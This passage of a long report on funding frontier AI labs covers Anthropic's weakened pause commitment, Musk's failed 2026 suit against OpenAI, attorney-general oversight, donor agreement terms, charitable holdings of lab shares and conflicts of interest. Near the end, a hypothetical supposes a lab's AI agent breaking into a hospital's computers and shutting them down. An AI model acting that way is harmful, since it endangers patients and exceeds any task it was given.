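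Anthropic's reason is that one company's pause does little good if the others carry on, because the less careful labs would set the pace and the lab that stopped would lose the means to influence them. According to thezvi, Anthropic takes the same position on slowing down in general in the prospectus. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will go further only if the whole industry does.

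This resembles Tallinn's argument that somebody else would have funded Anthropic anyway, and it may well be true. But Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, so it could have written this condition into the original pledge. The condition also removes most of the protection, because the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A lab with a long lead loses little by pausing.

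A policy that a company can rewrite is useful evidence of what its managers intend, but it can't bind them. One possible defence of Anthropic is that it broke no promise, because it changed its policy through a procedure it had set out in advance. A critic replied that following the procedure means little if a company predictably drops a commitment once it becomes too burdensome. For a funder, the critic's argument is stronger.

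Amodei answered Calvin by listing decisions that had hurt Anthropic, including strict filtering of biological information, the delayed release of Mythos, a clash with the US Department of War and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that they hurt the company substantially, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The decisions are evidence that the founders will sometimes put caution ahead of revenue, but not that anyone else can make them do so. The trust is not known to have resisted the change of policy.

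### What an early funder can still influence

Individual early shareholders now have very little voting power. Tallinn's $15.6 billion stake is about 188 million shares at the listing price. If all of them are Class A, they carry about 1.2% of the votes on ordinary matters, fewer than any one founder's personal shares carry. Moskovitz's stake is probably smaller. Forbes put the holding that he and his wife moved into a nonprofit in early 2025 at no more than 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

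Voting with other investors would hardly help, since all the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes, as Financial Express explains, and the founders own some of those shares. Anthropic also doesn't need its early funders' money.

Funders could sue the directors for failing to balance the company's purposes. Delaware law allows this at a listed public benefit corporation if the shareholders suing together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the listing price, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Shareholders could win against a board that ignored safety altogether, but probably not against one that discussed a risky release and went ahead.

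Before the listing, Anthropic said the trust agreement also allowed groups of shareholders to enforce it if they had held enough of the company for long enough. If that provision is still in force, it favours the earliest investors, who could use it to make the trustees follow the agreement. One critic feared that commercial investors would instead use it to weaken the trust.

Persuasion is the most realistic route left. The trustees choose most of the directors and gain nothing from a higher share price, so a funder with a good argument should probably start with them. It could, for example, propose an AI safety researcher for the next board vacancy, as Tallinn did with Muehlhauser. Employees with Class E shares are also worth persuading, because the founders may need their votes to overrule the trust. Many of these employees have pledged stock to charity and may already know the funders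 who work on the same causes.

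## Enforcing the purpose of a gift after the lab changes course

A donor who cannot outvote or persuade a lab's managers may still hope to hold the lab to the purpose of the gift. Under US charity law, state officials have most of the power to do that. Elon Musk tried to enforce that purpose himself when he took OpenAI to trial in 2026, but he lost without the court deciding what OpenAI owed him or the public.

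### What ties a charity to a donor's wishes

Every charity must spend its money on the purposes in its founding documents, and an unrestricted gift adds nothing to that duty. Open Philanthropy's general support for OpenAI was close to an unrestricted gift, although it came with a board seat.

A restricted gift is for a particular use that the donor names and the charity accepts, such as research on one kind of safety problem. A written grant agreement is a contract and can include any terms both sides agree to, such as publication dates, reports or repayment. In a charitable trust, someone holds money or property under a legal duty to use it for a charitable purpose. Donors usually create a trust with a formal document, but a court may also infer one from letters and conduct that clearly show the donor meant to impose that duty.

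The rules differ between US states. The table gives the usual position.

| Form | What the charity owes | Who can usually sue |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Spending within its own stated purposes | The attorney general; the charity's own directors |
| Restricted gift | The use the donor named | The attorney general; sometimes the donor |
| Written grant agreement | The terms it signed | The donor, as a party to the contract; the attorney general, if the charity misuses its assets |
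| Charitable trust | The trust's purpose, with a trustee's loyalty and care | The attorney general; other trustees; in many states, the person who created the trust |

Attorneys general hold this power because a charity's beneficiaries are usually too large and vague a group to sue for themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice says its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Enforcement isn't left to donors because they have given their money away, often for a tax deduction, and a charity's many donors could disagree about its purpose. But an attorney general has limited staff and many other duties, and a donor generally can't force one to act.

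California allows some exceptions. Directors, officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises can sue over a breach of charitable trust. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue over the terms of an endowment at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Musk's lawyers later cited the case. A donor who wants to be able to sue should therefore have a signed agreement that creates such an interest.

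### Musk's claims and the messages behind them

Musk's case relied mainly on messages that, his lawyers argued, attached conditions to the $38 million he later gave. In 2015, Sam Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that they had to discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

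OpenAI's lawyers replied that the gifts carried no terms specific enough to create a trust. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that one lawyer told the jury the money came without conditions, so Musk had no trust to enforce. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company also said it had spent the money "exactly as intended".

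This second argument could also be a problem for donors whose gifts are much better documented. A restriction on a gift normally applies to the donated money itself, which a lab spends quickly. If a donor pays for a year of safety research and the lab does the research, the lab has kept its promise, even if it sells the results for profit five years later.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring immediately but indicated that she would be inclined to block it if the gifts had created a charitable trust, Fortune (2025) reported. She also dismissed three claims that Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring them.

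Three of the 26 claims in Musk's complaint reached trial. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping gains that should in fairness go to someone else. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, according to Fortune (2026).

### What he asked the court to do

Press reports of the sum at stake range from $134 billion to $180 billion, a figure SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes to CNBC. The court papers show that the recipient of the money also changed.

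According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), the main remedy Musk sought in January 2026 was for the nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. His expert multiplied the company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that the expert credited to Musk's contributions. At the October 2025 valuation, $100 billion would have been about 77% of the nonprofit's stake, although Musk had given about 28% of the nonprofit's cash. The expert presumably credited him with non-financial contributions as well.

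On April 7, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk said he would seek nothing for himself. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, listed five orders he wanted:

- a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments to safety and open research;
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the company;
- the return to the charity of the two men's shares and other personal gains;
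- the return of everyone else's improper gains, including Microsoft's;
- the reversal of the for-profit conversion.

The notice gives no dollar amount. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's "amended" notice of remedies* (2026) suggests the new version would have appealed more to jurors who knew Musk was the world's richest man.

It also exposed him to a strong objection. OpenAI argued that the judge had already said he could not bring this kind of claim, for money on the charity's behalf. It added that California law lets only a director, enough members or the attorney general seek a director's removal, and that Musk was none of these. A donor in his position who claims the money for himself takes it from the charity he says he is protecting, but he may have no right to sue for it on the charity's behalf.

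The proposed injunction would have been hard to administer even if he had won. The judge would have had to supervise indefinitely any future product release, fundraising or corporate deal that affected the founding commitments. OpenAI said this would displace the two attorneys general who had just spent a year reviewing its structure.

### The verdict and what it left open

The trial began on April 27, 2026, in Oakland, California, and lasted three weeks. On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he filed the federal case on August 5, 2024. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he knew about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021.

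Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the judge had twice refused to settle the question herself because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

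Waiting may have seemed reasonable to a donor in 2019, when a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI and investors' returns were capped, so the mission could have looked intact. But if the three years to sue began when OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019, they ended in March 2022, months before it released ChatGPT. A lab can change course in small steps, and the time to sue over the first step may run out before anyone knows how much it mattered.

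The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict on the spot and adopted it in writing two days later. Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop if they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it or whether Microsoft helped. Nor did they consider OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct, including attempts to hire its staff for a rival, should bar him from winning. The judge was hearing Musk's expert on remedies when the verdict came in, and she ended that hearing.

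Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called it substantive because, in his view, it meant Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt has a point, since the jury rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when. But the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can cite the verdict on that question.

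The trial was about a promise, not about whether OpenAI was being careful with dangerous technology. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and would not let an expert use the word "extinction", according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. A donor who gave money out of fear of AI should expect a court to ask what the lab agreed to do and to show little interest in whether the fear was justified.

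Musk said he would appeal. Because his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, he first asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By autumn 2026 she had not done so and he had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary. In July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute, so a settlement could still end it. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge hinted an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had met the deadline was a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and winning the appeal would probably only get him another trial.

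### What the attorneys general can demand

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had much more success than Musk. OpenAI wanted their agreement before it completed the October 2025 recapitalisation, so they could make demands without winning a lawsuit. Delaware hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal. The resulting conditions include the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors and its safety committee's power to halt a release.

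OpenAI also has to keep the two offices informed. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires members of a committee of the nonprofit's board to be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company managers four times a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

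These duties would work best against a formal change to OpenAI's structure, which has to be documented and dated, and are much weaker against a bad safety decision. If the safety committee approved a dangerous model to protect revenue, OpenAI would have no specific duty to tell California within 21 days, and the nonprofit would not have to pay for experts to examine the decision. The attorney general might hear about it at the next quarterly meeting, or from the press or an employee.

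California also gets notice of a change but has no express right to veto it. The nonprofit's board can even give up the special shares that give the nonprofit control. The attorney general could go to court and argue that the directors had breached their duties, but he would have about three weeks to prepare if he wanted to stop the change before it took effect.

The memorandum contains no fine or automatic penalty. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. California's decision not to object also depended on OpenAI having disclosed every material fact, so the attorney general could reconsider that decision if OpenAI hid something. Donors are not parties to the agreement, so they would have to take any complaint to the attorney general.

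### What nonprofit advocates say is missing

Not For Private Gain saw one advantage in the conditions, since they now let the attorneys general enforce specific terms as well as general duties. But it objected that the company's board decides whether its own directors are independent. It also wanted the attorneys general to check compliance themselves rather than rely on OpenAI's word.

In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the charter as its principles, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain says the promise would have to be there to bind the company legally.

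The nonprofit could strengthen its own oversight by using a less noticed condition, which requires the company to supply the staff, technology and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board has the final say. The board could therefore give the safety committee a permanent staff now, though employees on loan from the company would be in an awkward position when inspecting their own employer.

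Other advocates object to the whole arrangement. In the 1990s, California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after their charitable assets went to independent foundations. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasts those foundations with OpenAI's two boards, which she says are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics, including Bell's foundation, to look for links to him.

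The health insurers are an imperfect model for a frontier lab because their successor foundations kept the money but gave up control of the business. OpenAI proposed roughly the same arrangement in 2024, and its critics fought it. Making the nonprofit independent of the company would protect OpenAI's charitable wealth, but someone also has to be able to stop a model release. A nonprofit with separate directors and the same voting rights would meet both needs, but the attorneys general required only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board.

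### What a funder can settle before paying

A donor has the most bargaining power before the first payment. The terms below can be combined, and if a lab refuses all of them, that refusal is useful information for the donor.

The donor can define the gift's purpose as specific actions that an outsider could check, such as publishing the project's results within six months. A purpose like "safe AI for the benefit of humanity" leaves almost everything open to dispute. But precise terms go out of date. Musk wanted open research, but by 2017 Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret, so a strict duty to publish could have forced OpenAI to release something dangerous. The agreement should therefore state who can change the purpose and on what grounds.

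A lab can comply with a precisely worded restriction and still, in effect, spend the gift on something else. If a donor gives $10 million for safety research and the lab cuts its own safety budget by $10 million, total safety spending does not change. The donor could detect this only by comparing the total safety budget before and after the gift, so the agreement should require both figures. If the donor cares what happens to the results, the agreement should also cover patents, software and trained models, which remain after the money is spent. Later investors may respond to these terms by demanding a waiver or paying less for their shares.

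A donor who pays in stages can enforce the purpose of a gift without going to court. If the donor promises $30 million in six equal instalments and stops after the second because the lab has dropped the purpose, the donor keeps $20 million. However, staged payments make the lab's budget less certain and may make hiring harder. The threat of stopping payment also weakens once the lab has investors, as it did at OpenAI in 2019. The method has failed if the lab misses its conditions and seems willing to lose the next payment.

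Reports take staff time on both sides, and a lab may demand secrecy in return. Late or vague reports are warning signs, and so is a report with no bad news in a year when the press found plenty. A report that discloses a new for-profit subsidiary may start the time limit for a lawsuit, so the donor needs a lawyer to read each report when it arrives. If the two sides want to negotiate first, they can sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while they talk. If the lab refuses to sign one, the donor has a reason to sue sooner.

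A donor can also require the lab to pass unspent money to another named charity if it abandons the gift's purpose. Requiring repayment to the donor is simpler, but the donor can lose the tax deduction if there is a real chance of getting the money back. Either clause is worthless once the lab has spent everything, so the donor can check the cash balance in each report to see how much is left.

Finally, the agreement can name an enforcer, such as another charity with a contractual right to inspect records and sue. An enforcer with no rival lab would be harder to dismiss than Musk, whose opponents could call him a competitor with a grudge. The enforcer needs its own money. Setting aside $1 million of a $30 million gift would leave about 3% less for the lab's work, but a trial like Musk's could easily cost more than $1 million. The donor should ask every year which records the enforcer has requested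 and what it has challenged. The agreement must let the donor replace the enforcer, and the donor should do so if the enforcer has requested nothing for several years or has started taking grants from the lab.

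## Managing charitable wealth held as lab shares

Better agreements can protect new gifts to labs, but most of the charitable wealth tied to frontier labs now consists of the labs' own shares. A charity that owns little else depends on one share price. If that price halves, the charity can make only half the grants it had planned, and it will have less influence over people who hoped for its money. A charity that also wants to restrain the lab may lower the value of its own shares by doing so.

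### The OpenAI Foundation's assets and grants

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The New York Times obtained the tax filing that disclosed the total. The Foundation is now the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing.

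The rights are presumably the warrant from the 2025 recapitalisation, which pays only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. If so, about 16% of the reported wealth can't pay for grants for years, if ever.

The Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025. The table compares that sum with its later commitments and with a 5% payout, the usual benchmark for US foundations.

| Sum | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
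|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Pledge of March 2026, for about a year | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| A 5% payout | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Commitment of October 2025, with no timetable | $25 billion | 15% |

A 5% payout would be about 200 times the Foundation's 2025 grants. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation received its 26% stake only in late October of that year, but it had given little before then either. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024 and received $4,433 in contributions.

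Almost all the 2025 money came from one programme for community organisations, which gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The average grant was about $195,000. The 2024 grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. Together, these two grants made up about a quarter of that year's total.

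Giving has since risen sharply. IT之家 reports that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion commitment, compared with three years if it paid out 5% of its 2025 assets annually.

### Does a payout rule apply?

US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. Public charities have no such minimum. A charity usually qualifies as public because it draws support from many people or does certain kinds of work. Either kind may have "foundation" in its name.

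The OpenAI Foundation is probably a public charity, so the rule probably doesn't apply. The best evidence is that private foundations face a 20% limit on business holdings, and OpenAI is unlikely to have designed a structure around a 26% stake that the nonprofit would have to reduce. This inference isn't certain, because the law allows grace periods. The foundation's tax return should settle the question, since public charities file Form 990 and explain their status in Schedule A, while private foundations file Form 990-PF.

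Even a private foundation in this position might not owe the full $8.35 billion. The calculation excludes assets that a foundation uses directly for its charitable work, and the Foundation could argue that its OpenAI shares qualify.

The Foundation could voluntarily pay out 5% a year. It would have to sell about 6% of its shares in the first year, and if it sold 6% of the remainder each year after that, its stake would fall from 26% to about 14% after ten years, ignoring new share issues. It would still appoint the company's directors, because that power comes from separate shares. It would have fewer votes to stop other shareholders from removing a director, but nearly halving its dependence on OpenAI seems worth that loss.

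### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic chose a structure with no payout rule. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (Sultan and Shah, Reuters, October 2026) describes a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved, a stake worth $75 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. The fund could give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI. Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political contributions.

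The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. A nonprofit foundation would have had to file public tax returns and pay out a minimum each year, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. In that report, Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University says the trade-off is that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic chose this structure for flexibility, which has some value because a charity might struggle to justify payments to well-off programmers who had lost their jobs to AI.

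A company that moves its own shares into a subsidiary fund has not yet given anything away. The fund gets money only when it sells shares to outsiders or receives dividends, the two routes Jay Ritter of the University of Florida suggests in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. When the fund sells shares, the other shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller part of the company. Until the fund sells, Anthropic's management can presumably change the fund's plans. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could probably claim whatever the fund still held.

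The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, these additions are discretionary, and as of October Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline or how it would calculate the 50% steps.

The way the steps are calculated could change the fund's maximum size by $120 billion. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic reaches $3 trillion. If each step is $500 billion, the company passes four steps, and the fund can grow to 13% of the shares, or $390 billion. If each step is 50% above the last, the company passes only two, at $1.5 trillion and $2.25 trillion, and the fund can grow to 9%, or $270 billion.

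Under either method, the fund grows faster than the company. In this example, Anthropic's value triples while the fund grows at least fivefold, from $50 billion to $270 billion or more. Anyone who cares about the causes the fund supports gains proportionally more from Anthropic's growth than an ordinary shareholder does.

### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, a stake worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. The shareholdings that Financial Express lists give nearly the same figure. The founders' 1.7 billion Class A shares were worth about $141 billion at that price, and 80% of that is about $113 billion. 世界新聞網's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language article based on Fortune's reporting, values the pledges at about $150 billion, presumably at a later share price.

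The same article reports that the prospectus calls the pledges voluntary and revocable. A founder who changed their mind would break a public promise but not a contract. The founders have not set dates or named recipients. Each can remain a member of Founder LLC by keeping as little as 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing.

Founders may well intend to give their money away and still not do it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects the new donors to feel more urgency, since many think AI is both dangerous and transformative.

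Anthropic encourages employees to give by matching their gifts of equity with non-voting Class N shares. According to one employee, the company adds three shares for each one that relatively early staff give, on up to half of their equity, and one share for each one that later staff give, on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $10 million of shares gave $5 million, charities would receive $20 million. The employee who described these terms has made a legally binding pledge of half his equity, which is a firmer commitment than the founders have made.

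Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the price falls before then, charities will receive less than they would have at the listing price, even if every donor keeps their pledge.

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will serve public purposes. The founders' $112 billion was about 7.5% of the company at the listing, and the fund is another 5%. Employees' gifts and the matching shares presumably make up the remaining 7.5%. Well over half of the 20% therefore depends on revocable pledges or on a fund that Anthropic controls.

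### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign contracts to donate part of any extremely large profits they later earn. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such sums. The obligation would work like an income tax, with rates that depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

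| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total for the year is $488.12 billion.

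A company that signed in 2019 would have given up much less in expectation, because it would probably never earn so much. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of such profits, continuing forever, discounted future payments at about 10% a year, and put the expected cost at $649 million. A rate of exactly 10% gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a commitment that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They also argued that a low expected cost should make the commitment permissible under company law.

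Neither leading lab would owe anything today, because if gross world product is about $115 trillion, the first payment falls due only when annual profit passes $115 billion. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, and thezvi reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Shares can fund work much earlier, because buyers pay today for profits they expect later. That matters to a donor who wants to prevent a disaster before AI transforms the economy.

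A windfall clause would be more dependable than a revocable pledge, though O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would escape it through loopholes, creative accounting or plain refusal. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar commitment, and it lasted six years before the people it bound agreed to replace it. A windfall clause would therefore need an outside party with a veto over changes. Even then, it would only share out the gains, not make a lab more careful. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it so that a company always has a reason to earn more.

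### Mission hedging

In mission hedging, a charity buys assets that will be worth most if the problem it works on gets worse, rather than those that will make the most money on average. If AI advances quickly, the shares of AI companies should rise, so a charity that works on AI risk and holds them should have more money when it most needs it. Tallinn gave this as one reason for holding AI shares.

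Suppose a charity thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely and can put $1 billion into AI shares or into a mix of other investments. A dollar does one unit of good if progress is slow and two if it is fast. All the figures are illustrative.

| Investment | Value if AI is fast | Value if AI is slow | Average value | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $3 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 3.2 billion units |
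| Other investments | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.7 billion units |

In this example, the AI shares do more good than the other investments although they are worth less on average. This result assumes that money is always useful when progress is fast. The shares achieve nothing if AI kills everyone, or if a crisis comes too quickly for anyone to spend the gains. thezvi similarly points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. If money is useless in half of the fast outcomes, the AI shares do 1.7 billion units of good on average and the other investments do 1.8 billion. They do equal good if money is useless in about 42% of the fast outcomes.

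A charity therefore has to sell before the dangerous period ends, and preferably before it begins. If a donor can't sell until next spring, or plans to wait for a higher price, their shares are a much weaker hedge than calculated.

The value of one lab's shares is also a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months in late 2026 and that its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections. A charity holding OpenAI shares could lose money because a rival had pulled ahead, even while AI advanced quickly. Shares in a range of AI companies and chipmakers would be a better hedge. Buying those shares from other investors on the stock market would also give no new money to a lab.

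Donors who worry about AI have another reason to diversify. By one rough estimate, most of the wealth of donors focused on humanity's long-term future is in Anthropic shares. These donors would all become poorer at once if Anthropic failed. If it succeeds, they will all try to give at the same time, so each extra dollar may do less good than the example assumes. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

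The charity must also spend the gains on the problem it meant to hedge. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected more money from donors. GiveWell mainly supports global health, which may be an excellent use of AI wealth but does not hedge against AI risk.

### Conflicts of interest

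A critic asked a researcher who left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude why he felt able to accept shares in the company. The critic argued that people who judge whether a model is safe should first make sure they won't lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. The researcher agreed that the conflict was real. He accepted the shares, partly because he could donate the proceeds and partly for his own and his family's security, but said he would keep the decision under review.

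Another Anthropic employee said he had never noticed the value of his shares affecting him when he argued for something that would cost the company money. That is weak evidence, because people often don't notice what influences them. He thought his friends at work and his wish to keep a prestigious job biased him more. He may be right, but a lab can reduce the bias from shares by paying people in cash, which is much easier than reducing the bias from friendships.

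Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares also has drawbacks. If the lab cuts their total pay at the same time, people who care about both safety and money will prefer jobs that make models more capable. Safety staff who hold shares may also be more persuasive inside the company when they argue for a delay, because they stand to lose as much as their colleagues. Outsiders are more likely to trust someone with no financial stake, so the case against holding shares is strongest for trustees and outside evaluators.

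Giving shares to charity doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. If a pause lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, the founders' pledged shares would lose $11.2 billion in value, based on the listing price. At an illustrative $5,000 per life saved, that money could have saved 2.24 million lives. A founder who would never risk a disaster for personal gain might find that number hard to ignore. A small increase in the chance of human extinction would outweigh those lives, but nobody can measure that increase precisely, whereas founders can check the share price every day.

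Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. But if the nonprofit keeps the shares, its funding for charitable causes still depends on Anthropic's share price.

The same interests also affect who gives away the OpenAI Foundation's money. Observer reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, will lead the Foundation's work on AI resilience, which includes model safety and protection for young users. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, will run its programme for civil society. They know the technology well, but they may find it awkward to fund research that makes OpenAI's products look dangerous.

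Grant recipients may also hold back criticism. Wolfolds told AFP that nonprofits tend to shift their programmes towards available funding. A small charity that has received $195,000 from the Foundation and hopes for more has a reason to avoid criticising OpenAI, even if nobody asks it to.

### Selling, separating and reporting

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different part of the problem.

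| Remedy | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selling on a fixed schedule | Dependence on one price | The pull towards growth, until most of the shares are gone |
| Separate trustees for the shares | The pull on people who make safety decisions | Dependence on one price |
| Irrevocable gifts | The chance that a donor backs out | Dependence on the price and the pull towards growth |
| Public reporting | Secrecy about holdings, sales and grants | The financial interests themselves |

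A charity that sells a tenth of its remaining shares each year will have sold about 41% after five years. It should set the schedule in advance, because directors can always find a reason to wait for a better price, and those who also sit on the lab's board know things that buyers don't. Selling will sometimes mean missing a large gain. FTX's estate, for example, sold shares for $3 each that later listed at $83. But a collapse would hurt a charity with planned grants more than an ordinary investor, and the charity would still hold 59% of its shares after five years if the price soared.

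The OpenAI Foundation could go further and move its ordinary shares to a separate charity, whose trustees would have no role at OpenAI and would only sell shares and make grants. The Foundation would keep the special shares that let it appoint directors, and its safety decisions would no longer affect its own wealth. It would still need money for staff. An endowment of $1 billion, less than 1% of the value of its shares, would provide $40 million a year at a 4% return. Most of the directors who would have to approve this also sit on the company's board, so they are unlikely to propose it without pressure from the attorneys general.

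Anthropic's founders could make their pledges irrevocable by giving shares to charities or donor-advised funds now. That would protect the pledges if a founder died, divorced or changed their mind. But US law sets no minimum payout for donor-advised funds, so a gift to one should include a date by which the fund must spend the money. Employees who can't yet transfer shares can arrange swaps with donors who have cash. The cash donor funds a project the employee has chosen, and the employee later gives the same amount to a cause the cash donor prefers. These swaps usually rely on trust, so the cash donor bears the risk that the shares fall in value or the employee backs out.

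Reporting is the cheapest remedy, but it has to be prompt. The public did not learn until December 2026 what the OpenAI Foundation owned at the end of 2025. A quarterly statement could list the number of shares held, the price used to value them, the shares sold, the grants paid, and the grants approved but not yet paid. Anthropic has promised a public-benefit report and could publish the same figures for its fund, which has no separate tax return that outsiders can read.

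## Tracing who bears the harm when a lab causes an accident

A charity that holds shares in a lab would lose money if the lab caused a disaster, but most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares. Those people can try to recover their losses from the lab, its insurers and, in theory, its financial backers.

### From the injured person to the funder

Suppose a lab's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts them down. The hospital can sue the lab for damages, but it would usually have to prove that the agent caused the harm and that the lab was negligent. It would not have to prove negligence under strict liability, a rule that courts apply to some unusually dangerous activities. Labs often use contracts to limit what they owe customers, but those contracts don't bind anyone who didn't agree to them.

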